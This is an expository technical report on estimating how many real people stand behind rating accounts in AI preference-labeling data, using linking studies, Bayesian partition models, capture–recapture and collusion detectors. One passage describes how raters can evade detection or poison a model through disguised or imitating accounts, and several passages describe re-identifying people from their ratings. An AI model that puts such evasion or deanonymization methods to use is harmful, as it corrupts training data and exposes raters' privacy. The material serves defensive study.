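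Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, measured that improvement on eight datasets with named or numbered raters. They profiled each rater with a learned vector, an average of representations of the rater's past labels, or both, and gave the profile to a language model. The profiles improved performance by 4% to 17% on four of the datasets with more than 50 raters. In the dataset most like preference labeling, 1,059 people chose the funnier of two texts or declared a tie, averaging 133 comparisons each. One of the models tested was 54.3% accurate with the texts alone, 56.7% with the averaged labels added and 58.2% with the learned vector added. Adding both gave 53.9%, slightly worse than the texts alone.

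A rough calculation shows how much this gain might help with linking accounts. Suppose A's profile correctly predicts 58.2% of B's labels if one person owns both accounts, and 54.3% if not. Each label then contributes about 0.003 nats, a twentieth of the earlier figure, and 133 labels multiply the odds of a shared owner by only 1.5. The true value could be several times higher, because the wrong person's profile might predict worse than no profile, and because a model's probabilities contain more information than a count of right and wrong guesses. Deng and colleagues did not test linking, but they found that the averaged labels formed clusters of raters with similar behavior, as a developer would expect if many separate people rate alike.

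Demographic differences do not seem to explain raters' personal habits. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, who had judged qualities such as the politeness of emails and the offensiveness of comments. Giving the model each rater's ID number improved its accuracy much more than giving it the rater's age, gender, race and education. Adding the demographic details to the ID number brought no substantial further gain. This suggests that a rater's pattern is more individual than a demographic type, which is encouraging for linking accounts. But neither the ID number nor the demographics helped noticeably for raters absent from the training data, so a new account has no profile until its owner has used it for a while.

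The same approach can be used to check whether several people share one account. In *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2014) described each film by a vector of features v and assumed that a person's rating is u·v + z plus noise. The person's profile consists of u, which represents their tastes, and z, their general leniency. They fitted one profile to an account's ratings, then two, assigning each film to the profile that better predicted its rating and refitting both. If the second profile reduced the error by more than a set penalty, they classified the account as shared.

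The researchers tested this on 272 real two-person households, merging each household's ratings into one account and mixing these with the 544 individual accounts. A shared account scored higher than an individual one 77% of the time. At one setting, the method found about 70% of the shared accounts, but 40% of the accounts it flagged were individual accounts. The 77% figure rose to 98% on artificial pairs of Netflix users, but those users had each rated at least 500 films, and the researchers had chosen them from accounts that their method had already classified as individual. The household result is therefore the better guide, especially since people who share a rating account are also often relatives or colleagues and may have a few dozen labels instead of hundreds.

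### What written reasons and working habits add

A sentence explaining a choice contains much more information than the choice. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, trained a language model to identify who wrote a single example from a dataset, choosing among the dataset's five most productive writers and "other". They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a writer's examples that the model identified with the share of its attributions that were right, and is 1 for a perfect score. For CommonsenseQA, whose top five writers had each contributed more than a thousand questions, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. For MNLI, where the top five had each written thousands of sentences, it stayed below 0.5. The people in this study wrote text rather than rating it, so the results don't show how well ratings identify people. The model also had many labeled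 examples from each writer, which a developer comparing two unknown accounts would not have.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied labels and written explanations together, using four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another. The researchers converted each label and explanation into a vector, removed the part that reflected the sentences, and trained a classifier to identify the annotator. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time from one annotation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50 annotations. Averaging improves accuracy because it largely cancels out the content of individual items and leaves the annotator's habits.

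Community Alignment includes written reasons for 44% of its comparisons, or about 29 for the median rater if they are evenly spread. The result from Chen and colleagues suggests that this might be enough to tell four people apart. Telling thousands apart is much harder, because each extra candidate adds another chance of a close match. Chen and colleagues also drew their test groups of 50 from the same 250 items, so the groups overlapped heavily and provide less independent evidence for the 96.4% than the same number of separate groups would.

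Forum posts provide the most direct evidence on linking accounts through text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) split Reddit users' histories in two, by date or by community, and tried to match the halves. Language models summarized each half, a search found similar summaries, and a stronger model examined the best candidates. In the most favorable setting, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of its claimed matches were correct. For users split across film communities, it found only 2.8% when 99% of its claimed matches had to be correct. The researchers note that two halves of one person's history are naturally alike, and that a person who keeps separate accounts may behave differently on each. In most of their tests, every account also had a match. Most rating accounts presumably have none, so more of the claimed matches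 would be wrong.

Working habits can help identify a rater even when they write nothing. Suppose a rater picks the first answer 60% of the time, while most people pick it 50% of the time. If the developer knew these rates exactly, 67 labels from a second account with the same habit would multiply the odds that it belongs to that rater, rather than an ordinary one, by about 4. But the habit may be uncommon. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read pairs of AI answers before choosing, found no overall bias toward the first or second, though individual biases in opposite directions could have cancelled out. It also captured rereading and going back and forth between answers, which a developer could include in a rater's profile. But people who went back and forth disagreed with others more often, so this behaviour may reflect a hard question as much as an indecisive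 person.

Response time has a similar weakness. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) estimated it from the gaps between submissions, discarded gaps shorter than one minute or longer than twenty, and warned that the measure may be imprecise. The gaps include any breaks and delays from slow internet connections. People also get faster with practice, so the same person's old and new accounts can have different timing.

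Habits in using a rating scale, such as avoiding extreme scores, can help identify raters who give numbers instead of picking an answer, but these habits are not always stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a PRISM rater who scored the same answer to the same question 87 once and 54 another time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters were much steadier at a different task, judging how similar two answers were. They gave consistent scores when the same pair returned later in reverse order.

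Some rating habits may last longer than others. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment, three times at intervals of five weeks to ten months. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the segment boundaries agreed at 0.47 to 0.73 and the labels at only 0.17 to 0.29. One person's reading of myths is weak evidence about raters in general, but it shows why a developer should measure drift separately for each signal. A rater's profile may not predict their labels well several months later.

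Raters can also hide their habits. At the assumed rates, someone who reversed about one in five choices on a second account would reduce its agreement with the first from 85% to 70%, the same as a stranger's. This would spoil some labels, but a person working for money has little reason to care. Someone trying to poison the model could reverse choices on unrelated subjects and leave the targeted ones alone. A chatbot can rewrite explanations in another style, and a script can add random delays. Chen and colleagues trained models to imitate the labels and explanations of particular annotators, so an attacker with enough of an honest rater's work could try to make a false account resemble that person's. These methods are therefore more likely to catch people who don't try to disguise a second account.

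### The risk to honest raters

A method that links two accounts can also link an anonymous account to a named person. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from about 500,000 subscribers, without their names, for a contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, matched some of these subscribers to public ratings on the Internet Movie Database and uncovered their apparent political preferences. Almost every subscriber had rated a distinctive set of films, so the matching worked even when the dates were inexact and some ratings were wrong.

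Language models have made it easier to recognise a person from their ratings. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a few ratings from one Netflix user and asked it to find that user among 1,000 anonymous records. They had changed half of the ratings by a star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks. GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time from two ratings and 99% of the time from eight. An older method designed for the task was right 56.0% and 98.3% of the time.

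Eight film ratings can identify someone when 67 preference labels cannot, mainly because people choose which films to rate. If one user in a hundred has rated a film, knowing that the target rated it narrows 1,000 records to about ten, whatever score the target gave. A second such film usually leaves only the target. When a paid rater is assigned comparisons, knowing which ones they judged reveals nothing about them. Ko and colleagues also copied the ratings they used from the record they were looking for, so they tested whether the model could find a known record, not recognize a person from new ratings.

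Chatbot users and visitors to voting sites choose their own subjects, and their prompts can be as distinctive as a list of films. Lermen and colleagues applied a similar method to partly redacted interviews in which scientists described how they used AI. It appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and it named two others who did not fit. The researchers checked the matches by hand but could not fully confirm them. In their tests on other profiles, each search cost $1 to $4.

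If a public dataset gives each rater a stable number, anyone who recognizes a rater from one prompt can look up the rest of that person's judgments, including those on politics or religion. Demographic details add to the risk. Orlikowski and colleagues found that these details helped predict labels mainly for raters with a unique combination of them, which in effect identified the person. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many open preference datasets omit rater numbers. This protects raters but prevents outsiders from looking for duplicate accounts. A developer can search for duplicates privately and publish only the results, but then everyone else has to trust the developer's count.

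## How can the number of people behind the accounts be inferred?

To count the people behind 10,000 accounts, a developer has to combine many weak comparisons into one consistent answer. Radar engineers face a similar problem. Each turn of a radar dish produces blips that show positions but don't identify the aircraft. A tracking program must infer how many aircraft are in the area and match the blips to them, a task that engineers call data association. This is difficult because some aircraft produce no blip on a given turn, and some blips don't come from aircraft.

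In the rating problem, people take the place of aircraft. If each account has a single user, the accounts are the blips, and the developer groups them by owner. If people may share accounts, the blips are work sessions, since one account can contain sessions from several people. A script that clicks at random resembles a false alarm. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Multi-Scan Data Association for Sets of Trajectories* (2023) describes a step in which the program cuts one object's track at some point and assigns the later measurements to a new object. A developer would need the same step for an account that its owner sold.

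Raters are harder to track than aircraft. An aircraft's position and speed limit where it can be a few seconds later, so a single radar blip can rule out most of the aircraft that might have produced it. No comparable law predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, so a single preference label can't rule out any of the people who might have given it.

### Models in which the number of people is unknown

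*Unifying Logic and Probability*, a 2015 review article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, explains open-universe probability models, which cover possible worlds that contain different numbers of objects. For raters, a possible world would specify how many people there are, which accounts each person owns and how each person judges answers. Many other statistical methods need a fixed list of objects to start from, so they don't work when the developer is trying to find out who the people are.

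*BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for writing such models. The name is short for Bayesian logic. A BLOG model describes how a world might come about, with some lines creating objects and others giving them properties. An inference program then uses the observations to infer which worlds probably produced them.

A small example in Wu's seminar slides, also titled *BLOG* (2009), shows how to infer an unknown number of objects from repeated observations. An urn contains an unknown number of balls, each equally likely to be blue or green. Someone draws a ball, notes its color and puts it back, ten times in all, misreading the color one time in five. The probability that all ten draws look blue is about 0.054 if the urn holds one ball, 0.027 if it holds two, and 0.001 if it holds a great many. Ten matching observations therefore favor a small number of balls, just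 as ten accounts with matching tastes favor a small number of people. This inference depends on knowing that green balls are as common as blue ones. If nearly all balls were blue, ten blue draws would be about as likely from a thousand balls as from one. Similarly, agreement on popular answers is weak evidence that only a few people are behind the accounts.

Russell's undated slides, *Some random thoughts and some potentially relevant ideas from AI*, apply the approach to Sybil attacks. His model first draws the number of real entities, typically between 100 and 10,000. Each entity is honest with probability 0.9. An honest entity has one identity, while a dishonest one typically has between 10 and 1,000. The program has to infer from the identities' behavior who owns which identities and who is honest.

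These assumptions describe a system under heavy attack. If 100 of 1,000 entities are dishonest and each dishonest entity owns 100 identities, they control 10,000 of the 10,900 identities, or 92%. That might be reasonable for a website where anyone can register, but a labeling company that screens its workers would need a milder assumption.

Russell's model also relies on links between identities, which raters usually lack. In his model, identities do business with one another and recommend one another, and two identities with the same owner almost always recommend each other. *SybilInfer* (Danezis and Mittal, 2009) likewise uses the links in a social network to calculate how probable it is that each account is fake. A developer would have to replace this part of Russell's model with evidence from the labels. Russell warned that an adversary "won't choose recommendation probability to fit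 our model", and an adversary won't choose ratings to fit a model either.

### Working out the probabilities for three accounts

A partition is one complete way of grouping the accounts into people. The developer first gives each partition a prior probability, based on how many people there are likely to be and how many accounts a person is likely to own. The next step is to calculate, for each group in the partition, how probable its labels would be if one person had supplied them all. Since the developer doesn't know that person's tastes, this calculation averages over the tastes a rater might have. The result is

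P(partition | labels) = P(partition) × product over groups of P(labels in group | one person) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same expression over all partitions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This updated probability is called the posterior.

A convenient baseline is the case in which every account has a different owner. Each other partition of the accounts has an evidence factor, which is how many times more probable the labels are under that partition than under the baseline. When a partition joins only two accounts, the factor is their same-person likelihood ratio.

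Suppose a developer has accounts A, B and C. Before looking at the labels, the developer assigns a probability of 0.90 to the accounts having separate owners, 0.03 to each of the three cases in which one person owns exactly two of them, and 0.01 to one person owning all three. The labels give a factor of 60 for A and B sharing an owner, about what 67 shared comparisons gave at the rates assumed earlier. The factor for each of the other two pairs is 1, so the labels are no evidence either way about those pairs. The factor for one person owning all three accounts is 20.

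| Grouping | People | Prior | Evidence factor | Prior × evidence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all separate | 3 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.304 |
| A with B, C separate | 2 | 0.03 | 60 | 1.80 | 0.608 |
| A with C, B separate | 2 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| B with C, A separate | 2 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| All one person | 1 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.068 |

The fifth column adds up to 2.96, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the posterior. The most probable grouping, A with B and C separate, has a probability of 0.61. The probability that A and B have the same owner is slightly higher, at 0.68, because they also have the same owner if one person owns all three accounts. The expected headcount is

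3 × 0.304 + 2 × 0.628 + 1 × 0.068, or about 2.2.

If the accounts supplied equal numbers of labels, the expected effective number of people is 2.1. A developer can calculate this estimate without deciding which accounts belong to the same person. The posterior also shows how uncertain the count is, since it gives a 30% chance that the three accounts belong to three people.

The factor for all three accounts differs from the product of the factors for the pairs, which is 60. Pooling the labels from A and B gives the developer a clearer picture of their supposed owner's tastes, and C's labels fit those tastes only a third as well as they fit a stranger's. A developer who compared the accounts only two at a time would miss this poor fit.

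The answer depends heavily on the prior. If duplicate accounts were ten times rarer, with prior probabilities of 0.003 for each pair and 0.001 for all three, the probability that A and B share an owner given the same labels would fall from 0.68 to 0.17. A developer could base the prior on an audit of randomly chosen accounts. With many accounts, the model can also estimate the duplication rate from the data, but the estimate will be poor if the labels are poor.

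A prior also determines how large the groups are likely to be. In many standard clustering models, the largest group grows in proportion to the data, which poorly describes a workforce in which some people open a second account. *Large-scale entity resolution via microclustering Ewens-Pitman random partitions* (Beraha and Favaro, 2025) develops a model in which the number of groups grows in proportion to the data while the largest group grows more slowly. This describes ordinary duplication better, but it is a poor fit for an attack, where one person with a script might open accounts faster than honest people join.

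Like the ratio for two accounts, the model will tend to count people who follow a common plan as one person, unless the developer adds the possibility that separate people are coordinating.

### Searching through the groupings

Three accounts have only five partitions, but ten accounts have 115,975 and a hundred have about 5 × 10^115. No computer can list all the partitions of a hundred accounts, so programs usually sample them with Markov chain Monte Carlo. A version suited to accounts works as follows.

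1. Start with any partition, such as one in which every account has its own owner.
2. Pick two accounts at random. If they are in different groups, propose merging the two groups. If they are in the same group, propose splitting it.
3. Accept or reject the proposal at random, with a probability that depends on how well the new partition explains the labels compared with the old one.
4. Record the current partition and repeat from the second step many times.

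After a long run, the share of recorded partitions that put accounts A and B in the same group estimates the probability that one person owns both. The average number of groups per partition estimates the number of people behind the accounts.

Milch and Russell (2006), in *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures*, used the standard rule for the third step. The probability of accepting a proposal is

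min(1, [P(new) × Q(new to old)] / [P(old) × Q(old to new)]),

where P is the posterior probability of a partition and Q is the probability that the program proposes that particular change. In the example, suppose the program starts with three separate accounts and proposes merging A and B. The chance of picking A and B is one in three in both directions, so the Q terms cancel. The merged partition is twice as probable (1.80 against 0.90), and the program always accepts it. When it later proposes splitting A and B again, it accepts only half the time. In the long run it therefore records the merged partition twice as often as the separate one, which is the right proportion. Because the rule uses only the ratio of two partitions, the program never has to calculate Z.

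A simpler program would move one account at a time, but it can get stuck. Suppose one person owns 20 accounts, and the program has put them into two groups of ten. Moving one account to the other group barely improves the explanation and may worsen it, while merging the groups corrects the mistake in one step. *A Comprehensive Bayesian Approach to Entity Resolution for Data with Multiple Truths* (2026) gives this problem as a reason for using split and merge moves. Entity resolution means working out which records refer to the same person or thing.

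Most random pairs of accounts in a large pool are clearly different, so proposing to merge them wastes time. Milch and Russell describe an earlier program for grouping academic citations that avoided much of this waste by first sorting citations into overlapping sets of roughly similar ones, then proposing merges and splits only within a set. It recovered between 93% and 97% of the true groups exactly. But a citation contains an author's name and a title, which identify a publication far better than a few dozen choices identify a rater.

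Russell's 2015 review described general-purpose inference for these models as too slow for most real applications. Beraha and Favaro have since reported a method about a thousand times faster than existing Bayesian ones, with competitive accuracy. It fits a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of using random sampling.

A faster program can still give a wrong answer. *Machine Learning Methods for Data Association in Multi-Object Tracking* (2018) warns that when the number of targets is unknown, sampling finds at best an approximate solution of unknown quality. A useful check is to start the program from several different partitions. If the resulting headcounts are very different, at least one run has not finished searching. Similar headcounts are less informative because all the runs may have missed the same possibility.

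### Why large pools need stronger evidence

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. Three accounts make three pairs, but 10,000 accounts make about 50 million. If a test wrongly matches two strangers only once in 100,000 comparisons, comparing all 50 million pairs will still produce about 500 false matches.

The share of matches that are false depends on how many true matches there are. If 500 people in the pool each own two accounts, even a test that found all 500 true pairs would also produce 500 false matches, so half of its accusations would be wrong. If only 50 people owned two accounts, ten out of eleven accusations from the same test would be wrong.

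A developer can use the likelihood ratio to calculate how much evidence is needed to link two accounts. If 500 of 50 million account pairs have a single owner, the prior odds for any given pair are about 1 to 100,000. To reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor, the evidence must multiply the prior odds by ten million, which takes ln(10,000,000), or 16.1 nats. The agreement rates assumed earlier give 0.061 nats per shared item, so the developer would need about 264 shared items. That is four times the total number of comparisons made by the median Community Alignment rater.

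False matches do more damage if the developer links accounts in chains, so that A matching B and B matching C puts all three together. If the test wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 5,000, each of the 10,000 accounts has two false matches on average. If these fall at random, the chains connect about 80% of all accounts into a single group, which is then counted as one person. Calculating probabilities for whole partitions guards against this because all the labels in a group must fit one person's tastes, which labels from thousands of strangers won't do.

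The required evidence grows slowly with the size of the pool, however. If people typically own at most two accounts, a pool ten times as large makes the prior odds for each pair that it has the same owner ten times worse, and overcoming this takes 38 more shared items. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a review of the field, similarly reports that accurate grouping can become infeasible unless the information in each record grows with the number of records, but that logarithmic growth may be enough. A developer who could give every rater the same several hundred comparisons might therefore manage a large pool about as well as a medium-sized one, though few developers would want to pay for that many repeated judgments.

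More labels also don't help if two people have the same tastes. *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering* (Johndrow, Lum and Dunson, 2017) illustrates this kind of limit with names. If someone tried to tell apart everyone in the United States by first and last name alone, guessing among people who share a name, only about 28% of the assignments would be right, even with no spelling mistakes. Noise would make the results worse. Johndrow and colleagues conclude that accurate grouping is practically impossible when there are many entities, few records for each and no further information. Their mathematical results concern continuous measurements rather than preference labels, but a large pool of raters with one or two accounts each has the same structure.

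### Estimating the total without settling every pair

A developer may be able to estimate how many people are behind a set of accounts without knowing which accounts belong to whom. Mistaking two people for one lowers the count by one, and mistaking one person for two raises it by one, so the errors can cancel. In a simulation by Johndrow and colleagues, increasing the noise greatly reduced the share of records that the program assigned correctly, but its estimate of how many people were missing from the records remained about as accurate. The simulation assumed that people's appearances in different databases were independent and that the noise was random, neither of which would be true of an attacker's accounts.

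Chen, Shrivastava and Steorts (2017), in *Unique Entity Estimation with Application to the Syrian Conflict*, estimated the number of distinct victims in four databases of people killed in Syria between March 2011 and April 2014. Many victims appeared more than once. The databases contained 354,996 records, which make about 63 billion pairs, and computing the similarity of every pair would have taken more than eight days on a powerful machine.

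The researchers used locality-sensitive hashing, a technique that tends to put similar records in the same bucket. They broke each record into short strings of characters and measured the similarity J of two records as the number of strings they share divided by the number of different strings in either. They then built L tables of buckets, using K random functions to choose each record's bucket in a table. Two records fall into the same bucket in at least one table with probability

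1 − (1 − J^K)^L.

With K = 15 and L = 10, the values used for Syria, this gives about 90% for records with a similarity of 0.9, but only 0.03% for those with a similarity of 0.5. The program therefore compared few pairs that were unlikely to match. It selected about 450,000 pairs in 127 seconds. A classifier trained on pairs that experts had matched by hand then labeled each selected pair as a duplicate or not.

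The selection missed some true matches, and each missed match makes one person look like two. To correct for this, the researchers checked what share of the known matches the selection had included, which was 83%. Suppose nobody owns more than two accounts, and a developer with 10,000 accounts finds 415 matching pairs and 9,170 apparently single accounts, which suggests 9,585 people. If the selection includes 83% of true pairs, there are really 415/0.83, or 500, pairs. The 85 missed pairs account for 170 of the apparently single accounts, though the developer doesn't know which ones, so the corrected headcount is 9,000 + 500, or 9,500.

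For Syria, the method gave 191,874 documented, identifiable deaths, with a standard deviation of 1,772. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group had counted 191,369 using a process based on matching records by hand. The two results are close but not fully independent, because the group also supplied the examples used to train the classifier. The standard deviation accounts for the random selection of pairs but not for the classifier's mistakes.

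Preference labels are less suitable for this method. The hash functions cannot match two accounts that judged different items. If two accounts made 67 judgments each, 26 of them on the same items, then at the assumed rates they would agree on about 22 of those items if they had the same owner and about 18 if they had different owners. Their similarity would be only 0.20 with the same owner and 0.16 with different owners. Even with K reduced to 1 and ten tables, the method would select 89% of same-owner pairs like these and 81% of different-owner pairs. It would mostly find accounts that had judged the same items, whether or not they had the same owner.

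An adversary can also break the assumptions behind the correction. The method assumes that similar records are more likely to be duplicates, but someone running several accounts can deliberately make them differ. The 83% would then come from careless duplicates that the developer already knows about, and would be far too high for the hidden ones. The method also assumes that any group of four or more records stays in one piece after the selection. This was reasonable for the victims, who mostly appeared only a few times. An attacker's 200 accounts could break into dozens of pieces, and the method would count each piece as a person.

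Ecologists use another method, capture–recapture, to count animals they cannot see all at once. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many of a second catch are marked. Suppose a developer recognizes 400 people in one week, 500 in a later week, and 50 in both. A tenth of the second group had appeared before, so the first 400 were probably about a tenth of everyone, and the estimate is 400 × 500/50, or 4,000 people.

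Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, applied this method to an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They estimated that a typical research laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers, and that newcomers replaced half of that pool in about seven months. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, also corrected for some workers being more likely than others to take part in a survey, and estimated that the marketplace had more than 100,000 workers. The gap between the two figures shows how much the estimate depends on who could have appeared in the sample.

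The simple calculation assumes that nobody joins or leaves between the two samples. If the developer in the example waited seven months and half of the workers had left, only about 25 of the first 400 would reappear, and the estimate would double to 8,000. The same error occurs if half of the returning people use a new account, because the developer doesn't recognize them. Studies that identify workers by their accounts therefore count accounts rather than people. An attacker who used 200 fresh accounts each week would raise the estimate to 600 × 700/50, or 8,400, even though only one person had joined.

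A random audit can directly measure how unevenly the accounts are distributed among people, which a headcount does not show. The probability that two randomly drawn labels came from the same person equals the sum of squared shares, and its inverse is the effective number of people. Suppose one person owns 2,000 of 10,000 equally active accounts. If the developer draws 1,000 random pairs of accounts and investigates each pair thoroughly, about 40 pairs will have the same owner. The audit would therefore reveal the problem, which reduces the effective number of people to about 25. The same audit would probably find none of the 500 pairs in the earlier example, but those reduce the effective number only from 10,000 to about 9,100.

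Concentrated ownership is thus both more harmful and easier to find by random sampling. The exception is when an attacker focuses on one subject, because a few hundred labels would hardly appear in a sample of the whole pool. To find that attacker, the developer would need to draw pairs from the labels on that subject. Each investigation also needs better evidence than the labels, such as an interview or a document check, or the original uncertainty will remain.

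### How close the existing tests come to raters

Open-universe models have worked well where the observations are informative. Russell's review describes NET-VISA, which looks for earthquakes and nuclear tests in signals from a worldwide network of sensors. It has to infer how many events occurred even though 90% of the detections are false alarms. In 2009 the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4% of the events between magnitude 3 and 4, while NET-VISA missed 11.1%. The model includes the physics of how waves travel through the Earth, so detections from several sensors can be used to confirm one event. A developer has no equally reliable model of how a person's taste produces labels.

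The film-rating study by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to the problem, because it inferred the number of people behind an account from ratings alone. For the real two-person households, it also tried to identify who had rated each film, but it did clearly better than chance for only 41% of households. It did worst when the two people had similar tastes.

The researchers then applied two rules to 54,390 Netflix accounts that had each rated more than 500 films. The penalty test described earlier classified 17,558 accounts (32%) as shared. The other rule flagged an account only if adding a second person improved the fit by an unusually large amount, and it found 4,072 (7%). The difference came from the choice of rule, since both used the same ratings and the same model of taste. Nobody knew the true number of shared accounts, so the researchers could not tell which rule was closer.

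None of these studies tests the whole procedure, from preference labels to a headcount, on raters whose accounts are already known. They also don't test whether methods for tracking aircraft work for counting raters.

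## How can copying and coordination be told from honest agreement?

Two accounts can agree because one person owns both, because one rater copies the other, or because both raters are good at the job. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to know how often honest raters would agree. For questions with right answers, that depends on how accurate the raters are. A developer can estimate their accuracy even without an answer key if the raters make mistakes independently.

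### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The Dawid–Skene model describes each rater by a table of error rates and estimates those rates together with the true answers. The fitting procedure repeats two steps until the estimates stop changing, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for both.

1. Use the current error rates to calculate how probable each answer is for each item. The probability that the true answer is A is proportional to P(A) × the product over raters of P(rater's label | A is true).
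2. Use those probabilities to recalculate each rater's error rates, by counting how often the rater gave each label on items where the answer is probably A and on items where it is probably B.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the accurate rater chooses A, the other two choose B, and both answers are equally common, the odds for A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. A majority vote would choose B. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve raters who made different kinds of mistakes on different kinds of items. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% of the true answers and majority vote recovered 79.4%.

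The multiplication in the first step is valid only if, for a given true answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Real crowds may break this condition even when nobody is colluding. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 datasets labeled by people and found that Dawid–Skene tends to be overconfident, meaning its answers are right less often than its probabilities imply. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, but so would other faults in the model, such as ignoring that some items are harder than others.

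Labels alone also can't show whether raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. If every rater is right 80% of the time, the labels look the same as if the correct answers were all reversed and every rater were wrong 80% of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that the model therefore needs an outside assumption, such as that a particular rater is right more often than wrong. Programs usually start from a majority vote, which assumes that most raters are honest.

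### How a few copies can take over the estimate

Suppose seven honest raters are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and three more accounts always give the same randomly chosen answer as one another. In a simplified version of the model, each rater has a single accuracy p and a vote weighted by ln(p/(1 − p)), and the program picks the more probable answer in each round. The table shows the results.

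| Round | Estimated answers that are right | Apparent accuracy of an honest rater | Apparent accuracy of a copying account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 74% | 67% | 75% |
| After one reweighting | 66% | 63% | 83% |
| After two reweightings | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The three copies win the majority vote whenever at least three honest raters happen to agree with them, so they match the result more often than an honest rater does. The program then gives each copy a weight of 1.09 and each honest rater only 0.70, so six of the seven honest raters have to oppose the copies to overrule them. After another round, even all seven can't overrule them, so the estimated answer is always the one the copies chose, and they appear perfectly accurate. If the copies chose answers to serve some purpose instead of at random, the estimated answers would serve it too. A simple majority vote among the seven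 honest raters would have been right 87% of the time.

Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, simulated crowds of ten workers. When five of them copied one another's random guesses on every item, majority vote and models that assume independence were right only about half the time. A method that allowed for copying was right more than 80% of the time when it had enough items. Three workers who always gave the wrong answer did less damage to the model that estimates each worker's accuracy, because it estimated that they were reliably wrong and used their votes as evidence for the opposite answer. With five such workers, it was impossible to tell from the labels which half of the crowd was honest.

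### Agreement beyond what accuracy explains

If two raters are each right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of items (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%. If they agree on well over 68%, something other than accuracy must explain it. For raters with accuracies p and q, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

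Song and colleagues' detector, PROCAP, assigns each pair of raters a probability H of colluding on any given item and assumes that colluding raters always give the same answer. If a pair would agree on 68% of items without colluding, their expected agreement is H + (1 − H) × 0.68. If they actually agree on 77.6% of items, H is 0.3. A penalty keeps H at zero unless the evidence of collusion is strong, which reduces false accusations.

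The next table compares independent raters with raters who share an answer on 30% of items, assuming the shared answers are also right 80% of the time.

| Outcome on one item | Independent raters | Raters who collude on 30% of items | Effect on the odds of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 68.8% | × 1.08 |
| Both wrong | 4% | 8.8% | × 2.2 |
| They disagree | 32% | 22.4% | × 0.7 |

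Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of collusion than shared right answers, because independent raters may both choose an answer because it is right, but they choose the same wrong one only by chance. A developer who knows the right answers gains an average of 0.039 nats of evidence per item from a colluding pair, compared with 0.023 for one who can only count agreements. If colluding pairs are as rare as the duplicate accounts in the earlier pool of 10,000, reaching the required 16.1 nats takes about 410 shared items with an answer key and 710 without one. Shared mistakes are even stronger evidence when items have more answer options. With four options, and mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong ones, independent raters would choose the same wrong answer on only 1.3% of items.

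Honest raters also share mistakes when some items are harder than others. Suppose two raters are each right 95% of the time on the easy half of the items and 65% of the time on the hard half. Each is right 80% of the time overall, and they are both wrong on 6.3% of items and agree on 72.5%. A developer who assumed all items were equally hard would expect 4% and 68%, and would find every such honest pair suspicious. The GLAD model corrects for this by setting the probability of a right answer to 1/(1 + exp(−αβ)), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is.

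Preference questions often have no right answer, so a developer has to look for shared unpopular choices instead of shared mistakes. If a share m of raters prefers answer A, two independent raters should agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², which is 0.82 when raters split 90 to 10 and 0.50 when they split evenly. Averaging this probability over all items gives the expected agreement.

Shared unpopular choices are weaker evidence of copying or coordination than shared mistakes, because an unpopular choice can be a sincere opinion, and people who share one minority opinion often share others. Two raters who both dislike flattery, for example, will keep agreeing with each other against the majority. Excess agreement on questions of taste therefore shows that two sets of judgments are related, but doesn't show how. A large group of copies also distorts the comparison by making its own choices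 look popular.

### Collusion detectors on real crowds

The clearest test on matters of opinion comes from *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014), which used ratings of 20 products, on a scale from 1 to 10, from 123 participants in a company's surveys. About 30% had admitted to colluding, in groups of two to eleven. The typical colluder wanted to be paid without doing the work, so one member of a group rated the products and the others submitted slightly altered copies.

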